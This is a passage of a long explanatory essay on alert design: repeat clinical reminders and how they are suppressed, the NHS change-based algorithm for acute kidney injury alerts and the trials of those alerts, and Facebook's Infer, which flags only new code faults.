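Suppose two clinicians see every patient twice a year, and a reminder disappears once a clinician accepts it. Neither clinician tires of alerts, but one accepts 30% of reminders and the other 15%. For every 100 first reminders, the first clinician gets 70 repeats, so 41% of that clinician's reminders are repeats. The second gets 85 repeats, or 46%. The second clinician has a higher share of repeats and half the acceptance rate, but repetition caused none of the difference in acceptance. Real reminders don't always disappear after someone accepts them, but a link between repeats and lower acceptance could easily arise this way without fatigue.

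Acceptance rates can also fall when people's behaviour stays the same. In *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support*, a redesigned alert went off 4.92 times per patient, up from 1.12 before the redesign. The extra alerts didn't change how often clinicians clicked the link, which stayed at 0.67 times per patient, so the click rate per alert fell from about 60% to 14%.

The definition of a repeat is also broad. Some diabetes tests are due every quarter, so the second reminder of the year can count as a repeat even when it is for a test that hasn't been done yet. Ancker and colleagues call reducing repeats a promising target, which is fair, but the hypothesis still needs to be tested in an experiment.

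### Responses to a new alert over time

Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians accept a type of alert less often after seeing it repeatedly across many patients, as distinct from seeing it repeatedly for one patient. They tracked 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six reminders introduced during the study. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season.

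This is weak evidence against desensitisation. Six reminders are few, and the clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year. As Ancker and colleagues acknowledge, the clinicians may already have become as unresponsive as they would get before the new reminders arrived.

An earlier study did find a decline. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks as they received alerts about patients who might suit a clinical trial. According to Health Data Management's *Study*, the physicians at first responded to about 50% of the alerts. The rate fell by 2.7% every two weeks before levelling off, and was 35% at the end. (Ancker and colleagues describe the fall as weekly, but 36 weekly falls of that size would have left the rate below 20%.)

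Habituation doesn't explain this decline well, because the alerts were infrequent. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports 907 alerts in total, or about five per physician, one every seven weeks. Referrals to the trial also fell much more steeply than responses did, from about 33% of alerts at the start to 9% at the end. Physicians may still have been reading the alerts but finding fewer patients to refer, or losing interest in the trial.

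### Override rates

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. An override can be the right decision, so a high rate doesn't by itself show that clinicians have stopped paying attention. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians went back through the records to judge whether each override was appropriate.

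| Type of warning | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 0–95% |
| Dose | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27–87.5% |
| Drugs for older patients | 14.3–57% |

The ranges are wide partly because hospitals use different warnings and reviewers use different criteria. Still, allergy warnings seem the safest to repeat less often. In a study of more than 150,000 of them, clinicians overrode about four in five, and reviewers agreed with over 96% of the overrides (summarised in AHRQ PSNet, 2019).

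Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at harm from drugs, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

### Allergy warnings for drugs the patient has already had

A patient's history can show which allergy warnings are probably false. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined all 101,492 allergy warnings that prescribers received in 2023 at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. The 9,111 patients had an average of 11 warnings each, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of the warnings. The prescribed drug was the one listed in the allergy record in only 9.7% of cases. The others involved a related drug.

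In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the warnings, although they did not test this.

The lower figure is much easier to defend because it excludes about 18,500 warnings for patients who had received the drug only before someone recorded the allergy. In some of those cases, the earlier dose may have caused the reaction that led to the record. Even a later dose shows only that the patient received the drug, and Masud and colleagues presume that the patient tolerated it.

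Their figures also show that an override reveals little about the prescriber's reasoning. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of warnings for drugs the patient had already received and 98.8% for drugs with no such history. When the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they still overrode 98.5%. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that many of these overrides may be automatic. If so, software that stops repeating a warning after one override could silence a warning that the prescriber never considered.

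### Snoozing a warning for a year

Another approach is to silence a warning for a limited time, as control-room operators do when they shelve an alarm. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) examines warnings about ibuprofen and similar painkillers at Sanford Health, an American hospital group. Some people have gene variants that make them break these drugs down slowly, which can raise the risk of side effects such as stomach bleeding. The software warns the prescriber when such a patient is about to get one of these drugs, including as a refill.

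From May 2020 to December 2024 there were 2,361 of these warnings for 978 patients. Acceptance, which meant changing the dose, choosing another drug or cancelling the order, depended heavily on the patient's previous prescriptions:

| Patient's last prescription for one of these painkillers | Warnings accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 96.1% |
| More than 409 days earlier | 70.8% |
| Less than 409 days earlier | 25.1% |

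Massmann and colleagues chose 409 days because it best separated accepted from overridden warnings in their own data. They suggest letting prescribers snooze the warning for about a year, or having the software withhold it for patients with a recent prescription.

A quarter of the warnings in the bottom row still led to a change. I estimate from the published rates that the row contained about 950 warnings, of which prescribers accepted about 240. Withholding every warning in that row would have removed 40% of all warnings and 16% of all acceptances. Some of those acceptances may have had little effect. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, many physicians who had complied with a warning later placed the same order again, so the researchers counted a repeat order within 48 hours as an override.

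The two proposals also carry different risks. A snooze starts after a prescriber has seen the warning, but a recent prescription doesn't prove that anyone has seen it. If a patient takes ibuprofen for months and then has a genetic test, the first warning would be due at the next refill, but software that looks only for a recent prescription would withhold it. Massmann and colleagues did not collect data on patients' health, so their study can't show whether either proposal is safe.

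Some alerts already go silent for shorter periods. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* describes an emergency-department alert that calls for a swallowing test before a patient takes medicine by mouth. If the clinician records that oral medicine is allowed, the alert stays silent for 24 hours during that visit.

A reminder that returns soon after staff postpone it may only add work. Chen, Cutrona and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, studied a reminder for staff at seven cancer clinics to ask patients about smoking. If staff postponed it, it came back after ten minutes or when someone reopened the record. It appeared 2.7 times for each time staff completed it, and 12.7 times at one clinic. Staff spent about 50 seconds per visit postponing it and about as long completing it. They marked the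 screening as done in 55% of the visits where the reminder appeared but recorded the results in only 32%, so some may have clicked "done" just to stop it. Chen and colleagues suggest a longer interval or a limit on the number of repeats.

### Tests of suppression

No published study seems to have withheld only repeated warnings and then measured both acceptance and harm. The closest evidence comes from hospitals that removed whole categories of warnings.

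*Clinician Alert Interactions and Antibiotic Exposure in Beta-Lactam Allergic Patients* (Foster, Quartuccio and colleagues, 2026) reports on a hospital that stopped warning prescribers when a patient was allergic to a different antibiotic in the penicillin family. The study compared 11,255 hospital stays from the six months before and the six months after the change. Among stays that included antibiotic treatment, the share with a drug from this family rose from 82% to 91.3%. The use of emergency adrenaline injections, a sign of severe allergic reactions, did not differ between the two periods.

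Such reactions are too rare for this to be strong evidence of safety. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* reports 18.6 severe allergic reactions per 100,000 exposures to antimicrobial drugs at one institution. At that rate, 11,255 exposures would lead to about two reactions. Patients with a recorded allergy probably react more often, but the study could still have missed a doubling of the risk. The hospital also trained its clinicians and revised its guidelines, so the change in prescribing may not be due to the missing warnings alone.

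*Suppressing the Penicillin-Cephalosporin Allergy Cross-Reactivity Alert* (Russell, Krekel and colleagues, 2023) describes a more cautious design at BJC, a hospital group in St. Louis. BJC suppressed a similar warning only for patients whose recorded reaction was not serious.

Changes in acceptance are also hard to interpret. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen this much without pharmacists paying more attention. If they had overridden 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without treating any alert differently. A useful trial would have to count how many of the important warnings clinicians acted on before and after the change.

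The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends limiting drug interaction warnings to severe risks and reviewing those that clinicians frequently override. It has no rule for a warning that a clinician has already overridden for the same patient.

### Reasons that stop being true

An override may be right on the day and wrong a month later. The studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues list the reasons that clinicians give, and several of the common ones can lapse:

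| Reason for the override | How it can stop being true |
|---|---|
| The patient has tolerated the drug before | The dose goes up, or the patient has a reaction |
| The clinician will monitor the patient | Nobody orders the tests |
| The treatment is short | Someone renews the prescription |
| There is no reasonable alternative | The patient's other treatment changes |

Suppose a doctor prescribes a painkiller for five days to a patient who takes a blood thinner, and overrides the interaction warning because the course is short. If another doctor later makes the prescription ongoing, a repeat of the warning may be the only prompt to reconsider. Software that suppresses the repeat relies on the first override, even though the longer treatment is more dangerous.

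The software could instead silence a warning only while the clinician's reason for overriding it still applies. An override for a short course could expire when the course ends, and an override based on a promise to monitor the patient could expire if no test result arrives. Massmann and colleagues suggest suppressing a warning only if the patient has already tolerated the drug and the dose matches. A new prescriber could also get the warning once, since the first prescriber's override doesn't show that anyone else knows about the risk. This depends on clinicians giving their real reasons, and Masud and colleagues report from informal talks with physicians that some just pick the default.

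Clinicians also want software to account for what is normal for a patient. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, one clinician asked whether noting a patient's usual low blood pressure could stop an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software would need to store the usual value and still alert if the pressure fell well below it. If it stored only that someone had acknowledged low blood pressure, it could fail to alert when the patient developed sepsis.

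When the record is wrong, correcting it is better than silencing the warning. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* discusses software that would suggest downgrading a recorded penicillin allergy after the patient has taken a related drug without trouble. A correction removes the false warning for every later prescriber and leaves warnings about the patient's other allergies in place. But a mistaken correction removes a warning they need, so hospitals have to decide who may approve corrections.

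## Kidney-injury alerts, which are triggered by a change

Hospitals already use one alert that allows for what is normal for each patient. It warns of *acute kidney injury*, a sudden loss of kidney function over hours or days. Doctors detect the loss mainly by measuring creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. People with *chronic kidney disease* can have high creatinine for years, so a high level alone doesn't prove a sudden loss. For example, a patient whose creatinine is 200 micromoles per litre (μmol/L) has an acute injury if it was 80 last week, but a long-standing condition if it has been 200 all year.

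The diagnosis therefore needs a reference point, and any alert for it has to be based on change. The alert also responds only to deterioration, because a fall in creatinine never triggers it.

Acute kidney injury causes no symptoms, so staff often miss it. It occurs in about 15% of hospital patients, and fewer than half of the cases appear in the patient's record (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*). NHS England (2014) told hospitals to install a standard detection algorithm in their laboratory software by March 2015. Some hospitals already had their own systems, but these applied the criteria differently, so one hospital could miss a patient another would have caught.

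### The NHS England algorithm

Each time a laboratory measures a patient's creatinine, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It finds the lowest result from the past seven days and the median (the middle value) of all results from 8 to 365 days ago.
2. It divides the new result by each of these and keeps the higher ratio.
3. If the ratio is at least 1.5, it assigns a stage from the table below.
4. If the ratio is lower, it checks whether creatinine is more than 26 μmol/L above the lowest result from the past 48 hours. If so, it assigns stage 1.
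5. If the patient has no result from the past year and the new one is above the normal range, it flags the result as possibly acute or possibly chronic.

| Stage | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 2, or a rise of more than 26 μmol/L in 48 hours |
| 2 | Ratio from 2 to just under 3 |
| 3 | Ratio of 3 or more, or a ratio of at least 1.5 with creatinine above 354 μmol/L |

The stage appears among the patient's results like any other blood test, and each hospital decides whether to do more. *Acute Kidney Injury Warning Algorithm Best Practice Guidance* (Hill and Selby, 2014) gives the example of phoning stage 3 results through immediately and stage 2 results within 24 hours.

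The algorithm compares each result with the patient's baseline without checking whether it has already sent an alert. A patient whose creatinine stays high therefore triggers another alert with each blood test, much as with a state-based alert. In *Acute kidney injury*, a study of the Grampian region of Scotland, Sawhney, Fluck and colleagues (2015) found that patients who reached stage 3 triggered a median of five alerts.

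### A sudden rise and a slow rise

Suppose a patient goes into hospital with a severe infection. Three blood tests in the past year showed creatinine at 78, 80 and 84 μmol/L, a median of 80.

| Day in hospital | Creatinine (μmol/L) | Ratio to lowest in past 7 days | Ratio to median | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | – | 1.03 | None |
| 2 | 115 | 1.40 | 1.44 | Stage 1 |
| 3 | 170 | 2.07 | 2.13 | Stage 2 |
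| 4 | 250 | 3.05 | 3.13 | Stage 3 |

On day 2 both ratios are below 1.5, but the rise of 33 μmol/L in one day is enough for stage 1.

If the creatinine then stays at 250 and the hospital tests it daily, the warning drops in stage and then disappears, although the patient is no better. Each hospital result enters the median once it is eight days old. By day 12 the median has reached 84, which lowers the ratio to 2.98 and the warning to stage 2. On day 15 the warning drops to stage 1. On day 16 the median is 170, the ratio is 1.47 and the warning disappears, because the baseline now includes results from the injury itself. Patients who are tested more often lose their warnings sooner.

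A slow rise may never trigger a warning. Suppose another patient is tested monthly, and after a year at 80 μmol/L their creatinine starts to rise by 5 μmol/L a month.

| Months since the rise began | Creatinine (μmol/L) | Median of the past year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 115 | 82.5 | 1.39 |
| 12 | 140 | 107.5 | 1.30 |
| 24 | 200 | 167.5 | 1.19 |

The ratio peaks at 1.39 in month 7 and then falls, because the median follows the creatinine up, just as the rolling average followed the chatbot's score. After two years the patient's creatinine is two and a half times its original level, and the algorithm has given no warning. With a fixed baseline of 80, it would have given one in month 8.

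With yearly tests, the same patient would trigger a stage 1 warning at the second test, since 140 is 1.75 times 80. The warning would suggest an acute injury, although the rise had taken 12 months. How the algorithm classifies a slow decline therefore depends on how often the patient has a blood test.

The algorithm misses slow rises partly by design, because it is meant for acute injuries and the laboratory still reports the creatinine level itself. Hill and Selby also mention a guideline that laboratories should phone a doctor the first time an adult's creatinine exceeds 400 μmol/L. That fixed limit catches some of the slow rises that a moving baseline misses, but only at a very late stage.

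### False alarms and missed cases

The best check on the algorithm's accuracy is *Maximising Acute Kidney Injury Alerts* (Sawhney, Marks and colleagues, 2015), which applied it to old blood results from 4,464 Grampian patients with raised creatinine. Kidney specialists had already reviewed these patients' case notes. The algorithm gave a warning for 90.5% of the 525 patients with a clear acute injury and 14% of the 2,185 patients who had only chronic disease.

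Those 305 patients with false alarms were about 20% of the 1,550 who had warnings. The true share may be higher, because the specialists could not tell whether another 445 patients had acute or chronic disease. If all 445 had false alarms too, the share would be 48%.

Stable chronic disease can trigger a change-based alert, and Hill and Selby point to the 26 μmol/L rule as the reason. A rise of that size is a third of the baseline for a patient whose usual creatinine is 80 μmol/L, but only about a tenth for a patient at 250, for whom it may be ordinary variation. The rule is a deadband with the same width for everyone, which is too narrow for people with high baselines.

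Using the lowest recent result as a reference causes another kind of false alarm. If a nurse takes blood from an arm with a drip in it, the fluid can dilute the sample and make creatinine look too low. A patient whose true level is 80 might get a reading of 50, and the next correct reading would then be 1.6 times the "baseline". Dialysis also causes false alarms, because it clears creatinine, which then climbs again between sessions. Hospitals can switch the warnings off for their kidney units, but not easily for dialysis patients on other wards.

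A hospital could cut false alarms by ignoring stage 1. In the case-note study, this would have reduced warnings among patients with only chronic disease from 14% to 2.1%. But it would have missed or delayed the warning for 67% of patients with a clear acute injury. A simpler rule that used only the lowest result from 8 to 365 days ago did worse than the full algorithm on both counts, finding 88% of the acute injuries and wrongly flagging 20.5% of the patients with only chronic disease.

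The other Grampian study looked for missed cases among 329 patients whose hospital records carried a diagnosis code for acute kidney injury. The algorithm found 300 of them. Thirteen of the 29 it missed could be recognised only later, when a fall in creatinine showed that the earlier level had been abnormal. For a few others, the median may have been too high to reveal the rise. Adding three more criteria, including the later fall, would have found 18 more coded patients but triggered warnings for 2,733 more people, or about 150 for each extra coded case. Some of those people probably had real injuries that nobody had coded, so the number of extra warnings per real injury found would be lower.

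If a patient has no creatinine result from the past year, the algorithm has nothing to compare a new one with. Wong, Casula and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing AKI from CKD*, followed 3,464 such patients who had a high first result in Leicester in 2019. Later blood tests suggested that 8.5% had an acute injury and 59.4% had chronic disease. The remaining 32% had no further creatinine result. One-year survival in this last group was 89%, compared with 88% in the probable chronic group and 72% in the probable acute group. Few of them are therefore likely to have had an acute injury, but many may have had chronic disease that nobody followed up.

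By contrast, of the 573 patients who were in hospital at the time of the flag, 29% probably had an acute injury and 17% had no further test. The same ambiguous message is therefore more urgent on a ward than in a family doctor's surgery.

### Two randomised trials

Perry Wilson and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of these alerts at the University of Pennsylvania and published it in the *Lancet* in 2015. For 1,201 patients, the system paged a clinician and a pharmacist within an hour of detecting the injury, with a link to treatment guidelines. Another 1,192 patients had usual care. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, reports no difference after seven days in the combined outcome of creatinine change, dialysis and death. The alerts didn't lead doctors to call in kidney specialists more often or prescribe fewer drugs that can harm the kidneys. The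 odds of death were 1.16 times as high with alerts, according to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.81 to 1.68, so a moderate benefit or a substantial harm remained possible.

Sawhney, Fluck and colleagues objected that the trial took its reference point only from the previous week's results. In the Grampian data, they found that this would have caught 74% of the coded cases instead of 91%. A patient who arrived in hospital with a kidney injury, but had not been tested in the previous week, would have triggered no alert or a late one.

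Wilson and colleagues' larger trial, published in the *BMJ* in 2021, had a similar limitation because it also relied on rises within 48 hours or seven days. It randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island between March 2018 and December 2019. Half the patients entered the trial more than two days after admission.

For patients in the alert group, a window popped up whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the record. It had a button for adding the injury to the patient's problem list and a link to a set of tests to order. If a clinician agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the window did not appear again for 48 hours, but only for that clinician. Wilson and colleagues mention no exception for patients who got worse in that time, so a patient could apparently go from stage 1 to stage 3 without triggering a new alert for a doctor who had already responded.

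| Measure | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death within 14 days | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Injury on the patient's problem list | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Order for a fluid drip within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Urine test within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Kidney specialist consulted within 14 days | 23.8% | 23.9% |

Clinicians evidently noticed the alerts, because they recorded the injury more often and ordered slightly more fluids and tests, but patients did no better. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of the combined outcome was 0.93 to 1.13, which excludes a reduction of more than 7%. Wilson and colleagues had considered 20% the smallest reduction that would justify interrupting clinicians.

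### Deaths in the non-teaching hospitals

The overall result hid a large difference between hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients (15.6%) in the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 33 of 386 (8.6%) in usual care. The relative risk was 1.82 (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72).

This result is hard to dismiss. Wilson and colleagues planned the comparison between hospitals before they switched on alerts at either of these two. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the relative risk only to 1.58. The death rate in usual care also matched the rate at the same hospitals two years before the trial, so an unusually low death rate in the comparison group doesn't explain the gap.

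There are also good reasons to doubt the harm. Wilson and colleagues grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, and six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways. A test of whether the effect on deaths varied among the six hospitals, which doesn't depend on any grouping, gave a P value of 0.05. That is much weaker evidence than the P value of 0.003 for deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals. At the teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly lower with alerts, at about 7.9% against 9.0%, though the difference could be due to chance. If the harm is taken at face value, the alerts may also have saved lives at the teaching hospitals.

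Nobody has found a mechanism for the deaths. The researchers tested whether extra fluids, drugs, specialist consultations or the number of other alerts could explain them, and none did. "We don't have one clear culprit," Wilson said in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021). His team calls the finding hypothesis-generating and warns against blaming teaching status. That caution seems right, but the result is serious enough that a hospital introducing such an alert should track deaths as well as how clinicians respond to the alert.

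### Alerts that recommend an action

One explanation for the lack of benefit is that the alerts identified a problem but didn't recommend a treatment. Hill and Selby's sample comment for a warning lists harmful drugs, a blocked urinary tract, hydration and infection for clinicians to consider. Each needs a different treatment, and fluids that help a dehydrated patient can harm one who already has too much fluid. Wilson and colleagues describe their alert as largely informational, with no advice specific to the patient.

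Other researchers have therefore added a *care bundle*, a checklist of recommended steps, to the alerts. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this combination in a trial of 2,208 hospital patients in China. It led to more treatment and more recorded diagnoses, but did not improve kidney function or other outcomes. *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients* describes a trial with 200 patients. Doctors in the alert group more often stopped blood-pressure drugs when a patient's pressure was low, but the main measure of kidney function was no better.

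The evidence from routine use is similar. *Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury on healthcare*, an October 2025 preprint by Xie and colleagues, compared patients across Wales whose creatinine had risen by slightly less than 50% with those just above that threshold. Small random variations decide who falls on which side, so the two groups should be alike except that the second is much more likely to get an alert. The estimated effect of alerts on one-year mortality among emergency hospital patients was an increase of 1.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a 3.1-point decrease to a 4.7-point increase. In one area, laboratory staff also phoned the patient's team and told them to complete a care bundle. This led to more repeat tests and recorded diagnoses, but no better survival or kidney recovery.

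Xie and colleagues also found no sign of the harm seen in the American non-teaching hospitals, though the subgroups they name don't include teaching status. Their method applies only to patients near the 50% threshold, who have some of the mildest injuries, so it can't show whether an alert helps someone whose creatinine has tripled.

Some studies are more favourable. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths but less worsening of the injury. Wilson and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of 64,512 patients in which mortality fell from 10.2% to 9.4% after a hospital system introduced decision support. Before-and-after comparisons can make an alert look more effective than it is, because staff who start testing more often also find milder cases, which lowers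 the death rate even if treatment stays the same.

None of these studies compared a change-based alert with a state-based one, so they can't show which rule is better for kidney patients. They do suggest that an alert can ignore long-standing disease, report a real deterioration and change what clinicians do, yet still not help the patient if the recipient has no clear action to take. The bundle trials indicate that the action must also work for that patient's particular injury.

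*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts with a very specific purpose, which was to get clinicians to stop drugs that could make a patient's kidney injury worse. The trial had more than 5,000 patients. According to a conference report in The Hospitalist (2022), the alerts led clinicians to stop significantly more of these drugs, but outcomes improved only in a subgroup. That subgroup finding should be treated with the same caution as the finding on deaths in the non-teaching hospitals.

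## Code analysis at Facebook that reports only new faults

Doctors who received kidney alerts often had no clear next step, but a programmer who learns of a fault in a program can usually respond by changing the code. *Static analysis* software looks for such faults by examining a program's code without running it. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey and colleagues (2010) describe a fault that their company's analyser, Coverity, found in the X Window System, which draws windows on many Unix computers. A programmer had left out a pair of brackets in a check on whether the user was the administrator, which let any local user take full control of the machine.

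The first run of an analyser on an old code base nearly always produces a long list of warnings, because programmers may have to follow the same rule hundreds of times and sometimes slip without an automatic check. Li and Yang (2022), in *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings*, ran the analyser SpotBugs on many versions of Kafka, a system for handling streams of data, and got an average of 27,911 warnings for 434,000 lines of code, or about one for every 16 lines. Many such warnings are false or trivial, and most would appear again after every run.

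### An overnight list and a comment on a change

Facebook's engineers first ran their analyser, Infer, once a night on all the code in the company's Android app. The Infer team went through the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 faults to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but the developers fixed almost none (Distefano, Fähndrich, Logozzo and O'Hearn, 2019, *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*).

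The team then set Infer to check each change submitted for *code review*, in which colleagues read a change before it joins the main code. Infer posted its findings as comments on the change, typically within 15 to 20 minutes. By default it reported only faults that the change had introduced, so it worked as a deterioration-only monitor. Developers fixed more than 70% of these faults. A slide in O'Hearn's *Keynote Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* dates the episode to 2014.

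Twenty or thirty faults is a small sample, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance. False alarms don't explain it either. Their rate was the same under both arrangements, and the team thought it was below 20%. Bessey and colleagues found that false alarms easily cause trouble at about 30%.

Facebook's developers gave two reasons for the difference. A report about unrelated code forces a developer to put aside one problem and recall the details of another, whereas the author of a change under review is already thinking about that change. It can also be hard to find the right person for a report about existing code. The developer who caused the fault may have left the company, and the fault may be irrelevant to the work of others who know the code.

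### Novelty, timing and recipient

Neither reason is about the age of the fault as such. Several things changed at once when Infer moved to code review:

| | Overnight list | Comment on a change |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the fault | Any age | Introduced by the change |
| Timing | During other work | While the author was discussing the change |
| Recipient | A developer chosen by the Infer team | The author of the change |
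| State of the code | Already in the main code | Not yet in the main code |

The comparison therefore can't show how much it mattered that the faults were new. Facebook could have tested this by sending developers a list of their own new faults a week late, or by commenting on old faults in code they were already editing, but Distefano and colleagues describe neither test. The factors are also hard to separate in practice, because only a new fault is sure to have an author who is working on that code.

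Other evidence suggests that people will sometimes fix old faults. Most of Coverity's customers ran it overnight, as Facebook had first run Infer, and one customer fixed about half of the 2,400 faults that Coverity found. Facebook's security engineers also used lists of old faults from another analyser, Zoncolan, because looking for security problems was their job.

Developers don't always respond to reports of new faults, even when the reports are well timed. They fixed only about half of the faults reported by Infer's check for concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined AI tools that comment on code changes on GitHub, where programmers share and review code. Only 0.9% to 19.2% of the tools' valid comments led to changes, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of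 valid comments by people. For one tool, the rate was 12.8% when someone had asked for the review and 6.8% when it ran automatically.

The advantage of reaching the author during review may also have shrunk since 2014, because authors now often submit code that an AI system wrote, and an author who never understood the code has no details fresh in mind when the comment arrives. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those who compared their reviews with the time before AI-assisted coding, 49% said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often.

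### Matching faults when code moves

Infer compares the faults in the new version of the code with a list of faults in the old version, so it has to determine which ones are in both. Line numbers are unreliable for this because adding a line at the top of a file changes the number of every line below it.

Many analysers identify each fault by a *fingerprint*, a short code calculated from features of the fault that shouldn't change when the code is edited. Infer's fingerprint uses the type of fault and the parts of the error message that don't depend on location. In GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning*, the fingerprint depends on the file's path. If the path changes between runs, GitHub closes the old alert and opens a new one for the same fault.

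Li and Yang tested a more elaborate method that they considered the best available. It first looks for a warning with the same type, names and line numbers in both versions. If that fails, it looks for one in nearly the same position relative to the edits, then for identical code, and finally for similar code in a file that someone may have renamed or moved.

In one of their examples, three identical faults on lines 201, 203 and 205 moved down four lines, to 205, 207 and 209. The method started with exact matches, so it paired the old fault on line 205 with the one now on that line, which had come from line 201. It then reported two faults as gone and two as new, although all three were still there.

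Li and Yang checked 3,451 of the method's results by hand, in four open-source projects:

| Label given by the method | Warnings checked | Label correct | Old warning still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1,445 | 999 (69%) | 446 (31%) |
| Gone | 2,006 | 1,278 (64%) | 728 (36%) |

Renaming and other reorganisation of the code caused 437 of the 1,174 errors, and shifted lines caused 366.

A matching method can match nearly every warning correctly and still produce results like these, because old warnings far outnumber new ones. Suppose a program has 10,000 old warnings and a change adds ten new ones. If matching fails for only one old warning in a thousand, the developer gets 20 reports, and half of them are about old faults. Li and Yang's own method detects renamed code and chooses the best overall set of matches instead of matching one pair at a time. It raised the share of correct labels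 from 64% to 90%.

The opposite error, mistaking a new fault for an old one, is worse for a monitor that reports only deterioration, because nobody is told about the fault. We can't tell from Li and Yang's sample how often this happens, because it includes only warnings that the method had labelled new or gone. If the fingerprint ignores location, the error could happen when a developer removes a fault and makes the same mistake elsewhere in the file.

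A *baseline file* records the faults that exist when a team starts using a check, so that later runs can leave them out. ESLint checks JavaScript code, and its *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) describes a simple version. The file stores only the number of times each source file breaks each rule. If a source file had two violations and now has five, ESLint shows all five, because the counts don't identify which are new. If it still has two, ESLint shows none, even if a developer has fixed one and added another. The certificate monitor had the same weakness when one certificate expired on the day the engineer renewed another.

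The stored count also becomes too high as people fix old faults. If developers fix three of five violations and nobody updates the file, three new ones can go unreported. ESLint prints a reminder to remove outdated entries, and *eslint-bulk*, a similar tool, recommends doing so periodically.

A change can also create a fault in code that it doesn't touch. For example, a developer might alter a function so that it sometimes returns no value, which makes a line in another file fail. The fault is new, but GitHub shows an alert in the review only if the change added or edited all the lines that the alert identifies, so the developer could finish the review without seeing the alert.

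### Upgrades that change the list

An improved analyser can also lengthen the list of faults, even if the code hasn't changed. The Coverity customer that had fixed about 1,200 of its 2,400 faults later upgraded from version 2.4 to 3.6, which found 3,600. According to Bessey and colleagues, the manager was furious that the upgrade had "undone" his staff's work and that the old version had missed so many faults. If the new version still found the 1,200 that remained, the other 2,400 were mostly old faults that it had detected for the first time. A rule that compared each run with the previous one would have reported them all as new.

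Some customers responded by never upgrading, or by refusing to upgrade before a release or a meeting with their managers. Others upgraded, then went back to the old version. Customers also objected when an upgrade stopped reporting faults they had already inspected, even if it reported many new ones. Coverity's developers tried to keep changes in the results below 5% per release, and they rejected techniques that might cause larger changes, including anything that relied on randomness. Some of those techniques would presumably have found more faults.

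These are a vendor's anecdotes about its customers, so they don't show how common such reactions are. But any monitor that compares its results with earlier ones faces the same problem when someone changes how it measures. GitHub records the analyser's version to help distinguish changes in the tool from changes in the code. A team can also run the old and new versions on the same code before switching, and treat anything that only the new version finds as an old fault. If the team then adds those faults to the baseline file, developers won't be alerted to them.

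### The unreported backlog

Bessey and colleagues report that, as a rough rule, companies fix all the faults on their first list if there are fewer than 1,000. If there are more, they record the existing faults and fix only new ones. Many companies arrived at this practice independently. It is sensible because much old code has run unchanged for years, and even a correct repair risks breaking something else.

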